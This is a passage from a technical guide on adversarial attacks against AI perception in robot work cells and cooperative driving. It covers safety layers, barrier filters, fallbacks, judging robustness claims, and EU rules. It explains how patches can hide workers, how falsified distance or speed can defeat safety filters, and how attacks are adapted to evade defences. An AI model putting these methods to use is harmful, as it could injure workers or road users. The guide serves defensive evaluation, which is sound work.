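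The cell's designer could raise $Z_d$ to 0.5 metres, which would increase the protective distance to 1.5 metres. This would protect against any attack that shifts the person's perceived position by up to half a metre, but not against a patch that hides the person, because the controller would have no measured distance to compare with the protective distance.

An attacker can falsify a person's measured speed as well as their position. ISO/TS 15066 lets the controller use the measured speed instead of assuming 1.6 metres per second. If an attack made a person walking at 1.6 metres per second appear to move at 0.4, $S_h$ would fall from 0.64 to 0.16 metres, and the arm could come 0.48 metres too close even if the system measured the person's position correctly. Assuming a fixed speed avoids this problem. COVR similarly advises using motion predictions to make the robot's work smoother, not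 to provide safety.

COVR's protocol also suits tests under adversarial attack. A tester moves a dummy towards the robot while a separate high-speed camera films both from above, against a grid on the floor. The tester can then compare the true distance between them, read from the recording, with the controller's estimate, both with and without an adversarial patch.

### Which protections depend on the deceived camera

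Some safety layers fail when camera-based detection fails. *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla, 2025) uses a single camera and a neural network to control whether an arm runs normally, slows or stops. If the system detects no one for 3 seconds, the arm returns to normal speed. A patch that hid a person for that long would let the arm run at normal speed beside them.

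| Layer | Does it depend on the AI camera? | If the camera misses the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety scanner or light curtain | No, if it can stop the arm directly | The arm still stops |
| Permanent limits on force and speed | No | The arm may touch the worker, but with limited force |
| Runtime monitor | Usually, because it checks the same images | The arm slows or stops only if the monitor notices something unusual |
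| Control barrier function | Yes, if the camera supplies the distance | The filter may allow a dangerous movement |

#### Separate scanners

A light curtain stops a machine when something interrupts its row of light beams. A printed pattern that confuses a neural network doesn't prevent a hand from blocking a beam. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) placed a light curtain across the open side of a work cell and connected it to a separate safety controller. The robot's own lidar could also stop the robot, but they left this function out of their safety argument because they had not established how reliable it was.

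A conventional Siemens emergency-stop system has a calculated dangerous-failure rate of $7.35\times10^{-9}$ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 15,000 years of continuous use. That figure covers equipment failures, not attacks. An attacker can also deceive some separate sensors. According to *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025), false echoes like those used against lidar also work on radar and sonar. A separate scanner still helps because the attacker has to defeat two different devices at once.

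In the CELL, the camera must also be unable to cancel a stop from the scanner, though it should be able to slow or stop the arm. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* adds conventional motion detection to an AI person detector, which helps detect people who are partly hidden or wear unfamiliar clothing. But the system also lets the arm keep its full speed near automated vehicles, so an attacker would benefit from making a worker look like a vehicle.

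#### Limits on force and speed

The protective distance makes a handover impossible at full speed, since the worker's hand must come within reach of the gripper. Power and force limiting solves this by allowing contact but keeping its force and pressure below limits set for each part of the body. These limits prevented severe harm in the 2022 cobot experiment, even though the arm hit people's hands.

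These limits protect people from an attack on the camera only if they don't depend on that camera. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used cameras to slow a robot arm to a speed safe for contact when a person came near. This shortened work cycles by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, but the arm doesn't slow down if the cameras miss the person.

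The CELL's arm should always move slowly in the handover area, whether or not the camera detects anyone. Slowing from 1 to 0.25 metres per second cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a sixteenth. Over the last 30 centimetres, the slower speed adds 0.9 seconds per handover. The right speed depends on the arm, the part it carries and where it could hit someone's body, so the designer has to measure the contact force. A slow arm can still cut someone with a sharp part or trap a hand against the bench. The designer must also prevent intruders from changing the safety limits, since IOActive changed a cobot's safety settings remotely.

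#### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks for signs that a model's output is unreliable. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) combines such a monitor with a neural network that predicts how a person will move. The system draws a sphere around each predicted joint position, sized from earlier errors so that it should contain the real joint 99.99% of the time. The arm moves only if it can stop before touching any part of the person represented by the spheres.

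The group estimated the rate of dangerous failures by taking the predictions that had failed on recorded movements and placing them at random around a simulated arm. Four of the 265 billion placements led to dangerous contact, from which the group calculated an upper limit of $9.5\times10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour.

This limit holds only for people and situations like those in the test, and an attacker can create different situations. The calculation assumes that at most 1.3% of predictions fail. If a patch made every prediction fail, the same formula would give about $7\times10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, 77 times as many, even if the attacker left the timing to chance.

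The monitor, which is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, was very good at separating ordinary images from a dataset of tigers, but the group did not test it on adversarial patches. In the failure test, it removed only 2 of 436 failed predictions. When it flags an image, the system uses its earlier predictions instead, which reduced interruptions by 24% on recorded movements. Those predictions last for at most 0.4 seconds, and a person can walk 0.64 metres in that time. Relying on them is sensible during a brief glitch, but the arm should slow down immediately if an attack is plausible.

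#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns safety into a number, $h$, that is positive while the robot has room to spare and zero at the limit. A filter between the planner and the motors lets a command through only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\gamma\,h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u$ the command, and $\dot h$ the rate at which the margin changes. The positive constant $\gamma$ determines how early the filter intervenes. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the filter lets it shrink, so it never falls below zero.

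For example, let $h$ be the distance to the person minus 0.25 metres, and let $\gamma$ be 2 per second. At a distance of 0.75 metres, $h$ is 0.5 metres, so the distance may shrink at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.35 metres, it may shrink at up to only 0.2 metres per second. If the planned command is too fast, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the inequality.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used a more careful margin, based on the smallest distance they expected while the arm braked. When no command satisfies the inequality, their arm brakes as hard as it can. In simulated runs of just over four hours, an arm with ordinary speed and separation monitoring completed 41 laps of its task, while one with the simpler of their two filters completed 994 but strayed from its planned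 path.

However, the filter guarantees safety only if the person is at least as far away as the distance it receives. If the person in the simple example is 0.35 metres away but the camera reports 0.85, the filter allows a closing speed of 1.2 metres per second instead of 0.2. Parma and colleagues also checked the person's position with a second, radar-based sensor, which makes such an error easier to catch. But their margin also depends on the person's measured acceleration, which an attacker could also falsify.

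A designer can subtract the largest expected attack error from the measured distance before calculating $h$, but this requires a realistic bound on that error. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), which studies small drones with unreliable satellite positioning, assumes an attacker who makes other aircraft look farther away than they are, with errors of up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction and 2 metres per second in speed. In the CELL, a bound of 0.5 metres would keep the arm at least 0.75 metres from the worker's measured position, so handovers would need a different safety method.

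### What standards allow AI detection to do

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066 in 2025, according to IBF Solutions. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the new edition also clarifies how reliable safety functions must be. Engineers grade this reliability by performance level, from a to e. Thumm and colleagues explain that collaborative applications commonly aim for level d, or between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour.

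Their system meets that rate in their test, but they call this "necessary but not sufficient". Certification also requires suitable hardware, checks that detect faults, and measures against software errors. Their system has only one channel, so it can't by itself meet a fault-tolerant design category such as Category 3.

The standards leave room for AI. The specification TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects, and *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2026) is a draft that would turn it into a full standard. Parma and colleagues report that certified systems for tracking people in real time are now on sale, but their certification doesn't extend to a neural network connected to an ordinary camera. Bricher and Müller say their framework is not a certified safety system, and Wang and colleagues warn against relying on theirs as a cobot's only protection.

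ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report, covers both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed series, TS 22440, which also considers how security threats can affect safety. The comment period for a draft of its third part closed in April 2026. None of these documents is legally binding on its own.

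For now, the CELL's designer can use AI detection to slow the arm early or plan a smoother path, while a certified scanner and fixed force limits protect people. Using the AI camera as the safety function would require evidence for the complete system, not just a good detection score. The CELL must also stay closed to visitors, because the part of ISO 10218 that covers robot applications excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

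### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power usually makes an ordinary factory arm safe, but it would make a walking humanoid fall over. Ding and colleagues' robot, a Unitree G1, therefore has to keep balancing after it stops. Stopping too abruptly can also topple it, and if the stop command arrives mid-step, the robot has to put its foot down before stopping.

The group estimated that the robot would take at most 1.1 seconds to stop after detecting a person. This appears to include the usual wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. But the system accepts delays of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, so an attacker who kept the delay just under that limit could stretch the total to almost 1.3 seconds. The protective distance should be based on the longer time.

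When the researchers cut the connection completely, the robot came to a stable standstill in all 12 trials. But 12 successes are still compatible with a fall rate as high as about 22%. The trials also don't show what happens if an attacker interferes with the balancing software.

Other robots need different fallbacks:

- A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop its load. One that stays closed might keep hold of a trapped hand, so the worker needs a way to release it.
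- A drone falls if its motors stop. Hovering is safer, but a drone that holds its position by satellite will drift if the signal is false, so it needs another way to measure its movement.
- A car that brakes hard at 100 kilometres per hour needs a gap of about 28 metres behind it if the next driver takes a second to react and brakes equally hard.

A human driver doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites research on patch attacks against driver-assistance systems, in which the driver's interventions could conflict with the automatic system's.

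### Attacks that aim at needless stops

An attacker who can't injure anyone may still want to stop production. In Ding and colleagues' cell, a worker has to confirm after every stop that it is safe to continue. If each confirmation takes one minute, ten false stops an hour would waste a sixth of the working time. A frustrated manager might then make the safety system less sensitive or switch it off, leaving the worker less protected from a later attack or an ordinary mistake.

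The cell can respond differently to its scanner and its AI camera. A stop triggered by the scanner should always require a reset. If only the camera reports a person, the arm can pause and then continue at its contact-safe speed once the image has been clear for a few seconds. The scanner and the force limits still protect the worker. The operator should record each disagreement between the sensors, since repeated reports of a person in an empty place may point to a patterned object or a faulty camera.

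### Choosing a fallback for the JUNCTION

At the JUNCTION, suppose a partner reports a hidden car that the ego vehicle can't check. An attacker can choose when to send a false report, so the operator should compare the worst outcome of each response, not just the average. In symbols, the operator looks for the response $a$ that achieves

$$\min_a\ \max_w\ h(a,w)$$

where $w$ is the true situation and $h$ is now the harm that follows. The table uses invented harm scores for a case in which another vehicle is following closely.

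| Response | Hidden car is real | Report is false | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down gently | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 20 | 20 |

Slowing gently is the best choice here. If no car were following, the harm from needless hard braking might fall to 2. Braking hard would then be the better choice, with a worst-case harm of 5. The ego vehicle should check the road behind with its own sensors, because a dishonest partner could also hide a following car.

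The best fallback also depends on where the car is. At 30 kilometres per hour, with a half-second reaction time, it needs about 22 metres to stop gently and 10 to stop firmly.

| Position when partners' data become unreliable | If its own sensors work | If its own sensors are also suspect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 22 m before the stop line | Continues at a speed that lets it stop within the distance it can see | Stops gently at the line |
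| 10–22 m before the line | The same | Brakes more firmly and stops at the line |
| Less than 10 m before the line | The same | Brakes firmly, even if it stops slightly past the line |
| Inside the junction | Drives out slowly if the way is clear | Creeps out if a separate short-range sensor shows a clear path, otherwise stops and warns other drivers |

The car should stay in the fallback until it has left the junction. Otherwise, an attacker could make it brake and accelerate repeatedly by switching between good and bad data. The operator also needs a way to turn off a compromised roadside unit, since its false reports could slow every car that passes.

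A gentle fallback limits what the attacker gains. Driving 20 metres at 15 instead of 30 kilometres per hour delays a car by about 2.4 seconds, plus the time it needs to speed up again. The delay would be a nuisance at rush hour, but much less harmful than making each car brake hard in front of the next.

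## Judging a claim of robustness

A good fallback limits the harm when perception fails, but someone still has to decide how far to rely on perception, usually by judging a claim such as "detects 98% of attacks" in a research paper or a supplier's brochure. A reviewer can ask the questions below about any such claim. The order matters because if the attack in a test was too weak, more trials only give a more precise estimate of how the system performs against a weak attack.

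| Question | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Did the testers adapt the attack to the defence? | The defence works only against attackers who don't know about it |
| Was the attack strong enough? | A failed search passes for the absence of a weakness |
| Does the measure match the harm? | A good score hides a dangerous outcome |
| Did the testers state the attacker's knowledge, budget and number of accomplices? | Readers apply the result to a stronger attacker |
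| Did they include a clean baseline and a random control? | Ordinary errors count as attacks, or false alarms go unnoticed |
| Did they test anything on hardware? | A simulated rate passes for a real one |
| How many independent trials did they run? | Luck passes for performance |

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Suppose a defence raises an alarm whenever a score $D$ gets too high. An attacker who knows this looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

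$$\max_\delta\; L(x+\delta)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

where $L$ is the damage to the model's output and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. With a low $\lambda$ the search tends to find harmful patches that the alarm catches, and with a high one it finds patches that are quiet but harmless. Testers should therefore try many values in between. Wang, Xu and Li did so for their joint-sensor check.

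Other defences alter the input instead of raising an alarm, and the attacker can account for the alteration when searching for an attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this on AI agents that read web-shop pages. When the defence compressed the images, accuracy was 40.0% (uncertainty range 28.3% to 51.7%) against an attack made without knowledge of the compression and 8.3% (1.7% to 16.7%) against one that allowed for it. The ranges don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to fully or substantially break 12 well-known defences for language models.

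Testing a defence on attacks it has never seen is useful, but it doesn't show how well the defence resists an attack designed to evade it. *CP-uniGuard* compares its defence with CP-Guard+ on two attack types left out of CP-Guard+'s training, and reports better results on both. Both attacks are standard methods that predate the two defences, so neither was designed to evade them. PoseGuard's most impressive result, detecting the attack in all 22 of Zhang and colleagues' closed-loop runs, has the same limit, because the attacker was sending the strengthened features that PoseGuard is good at detecting.

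### Gradient masking and weak searches

A white-box search follows the gradient towards more damaging inputs. Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides that direction without removing the weakness. Suppose the CELL's software rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before it looks for a hand. A brightness of 0.549 becomes 0.5, and so do values very close to it, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. But raising the brightness by 0.002 changes the rounded value to 0.6, a jump fifty times larger than the attacker's change.

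CodeFilling, the shared-perception system whose senders choose codes from a fixed list, contains a similar rounding step. When Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked it with searches that started afresh on each frame, AP never fell below about 0.78, even with five times the usual budget. An attack normally does more damage as its budget grows, so a plateau like this suggests that the search is stuck. HetPoison, an attack they had trained in advance, lowered AP to 0.709 with the usual budget. Continuing the ordinary search from HetPoison's result lowered it further, to 0.688, so the search had been missing more damaging changes within its budget. Masking means that a test has overstated a defence, but the defence may still be useful. CodeFilling held up better than the other four systems when each faced the strongest attack on it.

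A search can also fail because the testers set it up badly. On HEAL, another of the five systems, the search used in earlier studies lowered AP only from 0.866 to 0.822, while random changes within the same budget lowered it to 0.744. Reviewers should always be suspicious of a search that does worse than random noise. Here the steps were too short. The testers had sized them for the average feature, but most of the map is empty, so the features that represent cars could have changed much further. The same number of steps, correctly sized, lowered AP to 0.373, and HetPoison lowered it to 0.200, a loss of 0.67 compared with the 0.04 found by the usual search.

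The goal of the search also matters. Some image classifiers have an extra "dummy" class meant to absorb attacks. A standard attack counts as successful once the model prefers any wrong class. The dummy class is the easiest to reach, but reaching it does not harm the defended system. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that standard attack suites therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of these defences.

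A tester should run several kinds of attack from several starting points, and count a frame as a failure if any attack succeeds. The tests are also worth repeating from time to time, since *Claudini* (2026) found that AI agents can now devise attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods.

### Scores that miss the harm

SOMBRA hid one chosen car while barely changing AP, so a good detection score can accompany a dangerous attack. Conversely, an attack can fool a detector without changing what the car does. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested patches on stop signs. The most effective patch had a 71.2% success rate against the detector, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The patches were too weak at the distances where the car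 had to start braking. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one of the detectors still found the patched sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, after which the tracker kept track of the sign.

When the group redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car has to react, the rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The first result was a claim of robustness based on attacks that nobody had adapted to the whole car, so it didn't show that such attacks are harmless.

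For robot arms, task success is usually the misleading score. *SafeStage* (2026) found that, even without being attacked, robots broke a safety requirement in 70.84% of the runs in which they completed the task. About a third of all runs succeeded, and only about one in ten succeeded safely. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) therefore sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. Sorting runs this way is a sensible minimum for tests of the CELL.

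Safety scores can also mislead, because a robot that never moves will never hit anyone. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore checked what share of its safe failures came from robots that never touched anything. The share was zero in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite, and at most 7.2% in the rest. A test can also miss contact that did occur. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), which studies robots that follow directions through a building, points out that some software infers a collision from the robot's failure to move, so it misses collisions in which the robot slides along the obstacle. In the CELL, the tester should measure contact with a sensor on the dummy hand and not assume that an arm that kept moving touched nothing.

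### The attacker's limits and the comparison

Zhang and colleagues set a good example by stating what their attacker knows, controls and can change, how long it has to compute each message, and what accomplices add to the attack. A reader can compare each of these with the threat model for the JUNCTION.

A budget figure may mean little outside the paper that uses it. When Wang, Liu and colleagues raised theirs by half, random changes alone lowered HEAL's AP to 0.400, compared with 0.744 at the original budget. The slow search also overtook HetPoison in the ranking of attacks on HEAL and STAMP. A claim that a system "withstands" an attack is therefore incomplete without the budget and the damage that random changes do at that budget.

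The stop-sign study also shows why a clean baseline is essential. Its 71.2% is an average over distances from 4 to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres that detector couldn't find the sign even without a patch. The clean sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is 66%, so the patch added only about 5 percentage points. For a defence, the baseline should include runs with no attack, to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

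### What the hardware test included

"Tested in the real world" can refer to any part of the system. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed real signs and filmed them from a real road, but they simulated the car. Their simulator dropped detections at the rates they had measured, but independently of one another. This may have helped the tracker, because a real patch can hide a sign for many frames in a row. A reviewer should ask which of the sensor, the software, the robot and the person were real, and whether the robot's movements changed what the camera saw next.

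### Reading small trials

Hardware tests are slow, so they tend to be small. In the test of the joint-sensor check, the attacked arm completed its task in 5 of 20 runs without the defence. The observed rate is 25%, but a different 20 runs would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For $x$ successes in $n$ independent runs, its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ satisfy

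$$\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

For 5 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 9% to 49%. At the lower end, 5 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, 5 or fewer would.

The defence detected the attack in all 20 runs. If its true detection rate were $p$, the chance of that would be $p^{20}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is 0.861. The result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above about 86%. For PoseGuard's 22 out of 22, the bound is about 87%.

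| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-sensor check, no attack | 19 of 20 | 75–99.9% |
| Joint-sensor check, attack without defence | 5 of 20 | 9–49% |
| Joint-sensor check, attack with defence | 16 of 20 | 56–94% |
| CertVLA, attack without defence | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| CertVLA, attack with defence | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Small trials can establish a large effect. If the joint-sensor check made no difference, a gap as wide as 5 versus 16 successes would occur in about one in 800 experiments. But in Lu and colleagues' test of CertVLA, a gap of two runs in ten would occur by chance about two times in three. Reliably detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% takes roughly 100 runs per condition.

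These calculations assume independent runs, but frames from the same video are not independent. Wang, Xu and Li measured detection on 280 attacked images per task suite, seven from each of 40 runs. For a detector that made no mistakes on such a set, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.1% if every image were treated as independent, but about 7.5% if each run were treated as a single trial.

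### Why random trials can't bound a searching attacker

A confidence interval describes conditions like those in the test. An attacker searches for conditions that cause failures instead of drawing them at random, so even a very large number of clean trials puts no limit on what the attacker will find.

In the simple 10,000-pixel hand detector described earlier, random noise would have to shift the score by 75 times its usual amount to hide the hand, which would not happen in any number of trials a tester could run. But a single step along the gradient hides the hand with changes no larger than the noise.

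Showing that failures are rare does little to establish robustness against an attacker. A patch of 10 × 10 black or white squares has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$. If only one in a billion of them hid a hand, a million random patches would probably include none that did, but there would still be about $10^{21}$ harmful patterns for the attacker to find.

An attacker can also stay inactive until testing is over. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that testing before approval cannot rule out such an attacker, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

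### Which evidence counts for most

One successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness. Supporting evidence is harder to rank, but the order below is reasonable for judging whether an attacker can cause harm.

| Evidence | What it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proof within a limit | No attack within the limit can change the certified output | Larger attacks, and harm that the proof doesn't cover |
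| Independent red-teaming | Skilled outsiders with stated access and time failed to cause the harm | Better attackers and later methods |
| Developer's own attacks | The defence stops the attacks its designers tried | The designers may have stopped too early |
| Operating record | Ordinary failures and false alarms are rare | Attacks that nobody has attempted |

A proof is the strongest evidence of robustness only if its limit covers the threat model. CertVLA's proof covers patches up to a certain size, and it guarantees that actions will be similar, not that they will be safe. *Position* (2025) argues in its full title that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security". If a patch is twice as large as the limit, a good red-team result is better evidence than the proof.

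Independent testers have less reason than a system's builders to stop when the first attack fails. Their results can also make a system look safer. For example, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that published attacks on road signs mostly failed on commercial cars. A red-team report is useful only if it includes how long the team worked and what access it had, since a week of testing without the model's parameters may show very little.

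The operating record is the weakest evidence about attacks, although it is the best evidence about ordinary faults. A work cell that performs 1,000 handovers a day, 250 days a year, would complete 1.25 million in five years. If none caused an injury, the rate of accidental injury under those conditions is probably below 2.4 per million handovers. If nobody attacked the cell in that time, the record provides no evidence about what an attack would do.

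### Shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks could save reviewers from judging every test from scratch. They are most mature for image classifiers, where researchers have long compared defences on the same small photographs with the same limit on pixel changes. Even there, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that models did worse than random guessing on a broader benchmark when judged by their worst result across attacks. That benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tried nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models.

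*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes VLA-Risk as one of the first unified benchmarks for VLA models under adversarial conditions. The recent benchmark AttackVLA covers both adversarial and backdoor attacks. LIBERO-Plus is valuable for testing changes in conditions such as lighting and background, but it involves no attacker. *SafeStage*, *SafeVLA-Bench* and *ForesightSafety-VLA* measure safety more carefully than older benchmarks, but their main results describe robot behavior in ordinary runs.

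Collaborative perception has fewer shared benchmarks. CP-GuardBench provides shared data for training and testing detectors of malicious partners. Wang, Liu and colleagues published code that applies the same budget, goal and data path to five systems, which makes their attacks unusually easy to compare. Most other studies add their own attacks to ordinary driving datasets, so detection rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

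No widely used benchmark yet appears to combine adaptive attacks, a measure of injury and real robots. A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier to defend against once designers know what is in it. One remedy is to use AI agents to design attacks for each new defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether agents can break published image defences by themselves, and those that do this well could take on that role.

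### A supplier's claim for the CELL

Suppose a supplier offers a patch filter for the CELL's camera and claims it keeps hand detection "98% reliable under adversarial attack". The supplier printed five published patches and filmed 20 handovers with them, keeping ten consecutive frames from each at ten frames per second. With the filter, the detector found the hand in 196 of the 200 frames, compared with 120 without it. The four misses were consecutive frames from one handover.

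| Question | Supplier's evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted attack? | Patches made for the unfiltered detector | No. The 98% applies to attackers who don't know about the filter |
| Strong enough? | No search through the filter | Unknown. The filter may only mask the gradient |
| Measure matches harm? | Share of frames with a detected hand | No. Nothing on contact, distance or speed |
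| Attacker stated? | Patch size only | Incomplete. Knowledge, preparation time and number of patches are missing |
| Baseline and control? | Unfiltered detector | Incomplete. No patch-free handovers and no random pattern |
| Hardware? | Real prints and camera, arm switched off | Tests perception, not the robot's response |
| Independent trials? | 200 frames from 20 handovers | 20 trials at most |

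The filter probably helps against these five patches. But one of the 20 handovers contained a detection gap of about 0.4 seconds, and the 95% interval for the rate of handovers with a gap runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If the worker and the arm close at 2.6 metres per second, as before, the distance between them shrinks by 1.04 metres in 0.4 seconds, which is almost all of the 1.05-metre protective distance. A detector that finds the hand in 98% of frames can therefore still allow a collision.

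The buyer should ask the supplier to give an independent team access to the detector and the filter, and several weeks to optimise patches against both. The team should then run the complete arm with a dummy hand, using its strongest patches and the same controls as in the single-robot tests, and record the arm's speed at every contact. If the arm reaches the dummy at an unsafe speed even once, the claim fails for that attacker. If 300 varied handovers with the strongest patch produce no unsafe contact, the rate of unsafe contact for that patch is probably below 1%, though a stronger patch may exist.

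Until the supplier provides those results, the cell's operator can use the filter to slow the arm earlier but should set the scanner and the force limits as if the filter weren't there.

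## Meeting legal duties and responding to attacks

As of December 2026, EU law does not yet specifically require cobot suppliers to provide adversarial tests. Most of the relevant rules take effect between January 2027 and August 2028, and legislators have already moved some of the dates.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots and other machines, but not road vehicles | Applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies |
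| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products with digital elements, but not cars | Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Most others apply from 11 December 2027 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars and other road vehicles | Applies to all new vehicles in the EU |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published, but voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

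### Rules for the CELL

The next of these to take effect is the Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Its section on corruption requires the maker to identify the software and data on which safety depends and to protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also record any intervention in its software. These requirements cover an intruder who changes an arm's safety settings over the network, but probably not a printed pattern on a parts bin, which doesn't change the software or stored data.

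A separate, broader requirement is that control systems must withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. In 2022, researchers used a printed patch to make a cobot reach for a person's hand, so a maker would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. It is less clear whether a worker employed in the cell counts as a third party. A cell that goes into service before 20 January 2027 stays under the older Directive, which requires control systems to withstand external influences but doesn't mention attackers.

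Makers have had little guidance on how to comply. EVS's *prEN 50742* (2025) describes a draft standard on protecting machines against corruption, and *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025) reports that the European Commission plans to publish a guide by January 2027. In January 2026, five associations of machinery makers used CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) to ask for a delay until 11 December 2027. They put the cost of compliance at over €1 million per product platform, about 90% of which is the pay of six full-time staff for two years. They mainly object to doing similar work twice, for this Regulation and for the Cyber Resilience Act, so a delay would not remove most of the work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*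 (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

Article 15 of the AI Act is more specific. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, makers of high-risk AI systems must take measures against adversarial examples and against poisoned data and models. The Article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't define a minimum. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for measuring robustness.

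Article 15 also will not apply directly to the CELL, because in July 2026 the European Union moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that imposes these duties. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for AI safety components to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

In the meantime, a buyer can require ISO 10218:2025 in the contract. The new edition calls for makers and integrators to consider security threats that could affect safety. Following a standard gives a maker a legal presumption of compliance only for the requirements the standard covers, and only if the EU has listed it in its Official Journal.

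### Rules for the JUNCTION

UN Regulation 155 is the main security rule for cars. A manufacturer must run an approved system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, assess the risks to each vehicle type, detect attacks and be able to analyse them afterwards. The Regulation sets no minimum detection rate, so two approved cars may differ greatly in how well they resist false data from a partner.

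The roadside unit falls under the Cyber Resilience Act. Its detector may also be a high-risk AI system, because the AI Act lists safety components in road traffic management as high-risk. Article 15 would then apply from 2 December 2027. However, the European Union's July amendment lets a maker keep selling a model without meeting Article 15 if the model was on the market before that date and its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A city that buys roadside units in 2027 could therefore wait three years for the robustness the law requires, unless it puts adversarial testing in the contract.

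The reporting duties already apply. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product or a severe incident affecting the product's security. A full notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month for an incident or 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations that maintain open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing the product. Manufacturers file their reports on a shared platform, which was live by mid-September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

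*CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the reporting duty covers old products, even ones the maker no longer supports. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw without the owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on their own robot doesn't trigger it. It is uncertain whether a printed patch exploits a "vulnerability", since nearly every detector can be fooled by one. A maker in doubt can report voluntarily.

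### The US position

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15 for robots. The workplace regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for industrial robots and relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes non-binding cybersecurity guidance but can treat a security flaw as a safety defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers remotely took control of a Jeep.

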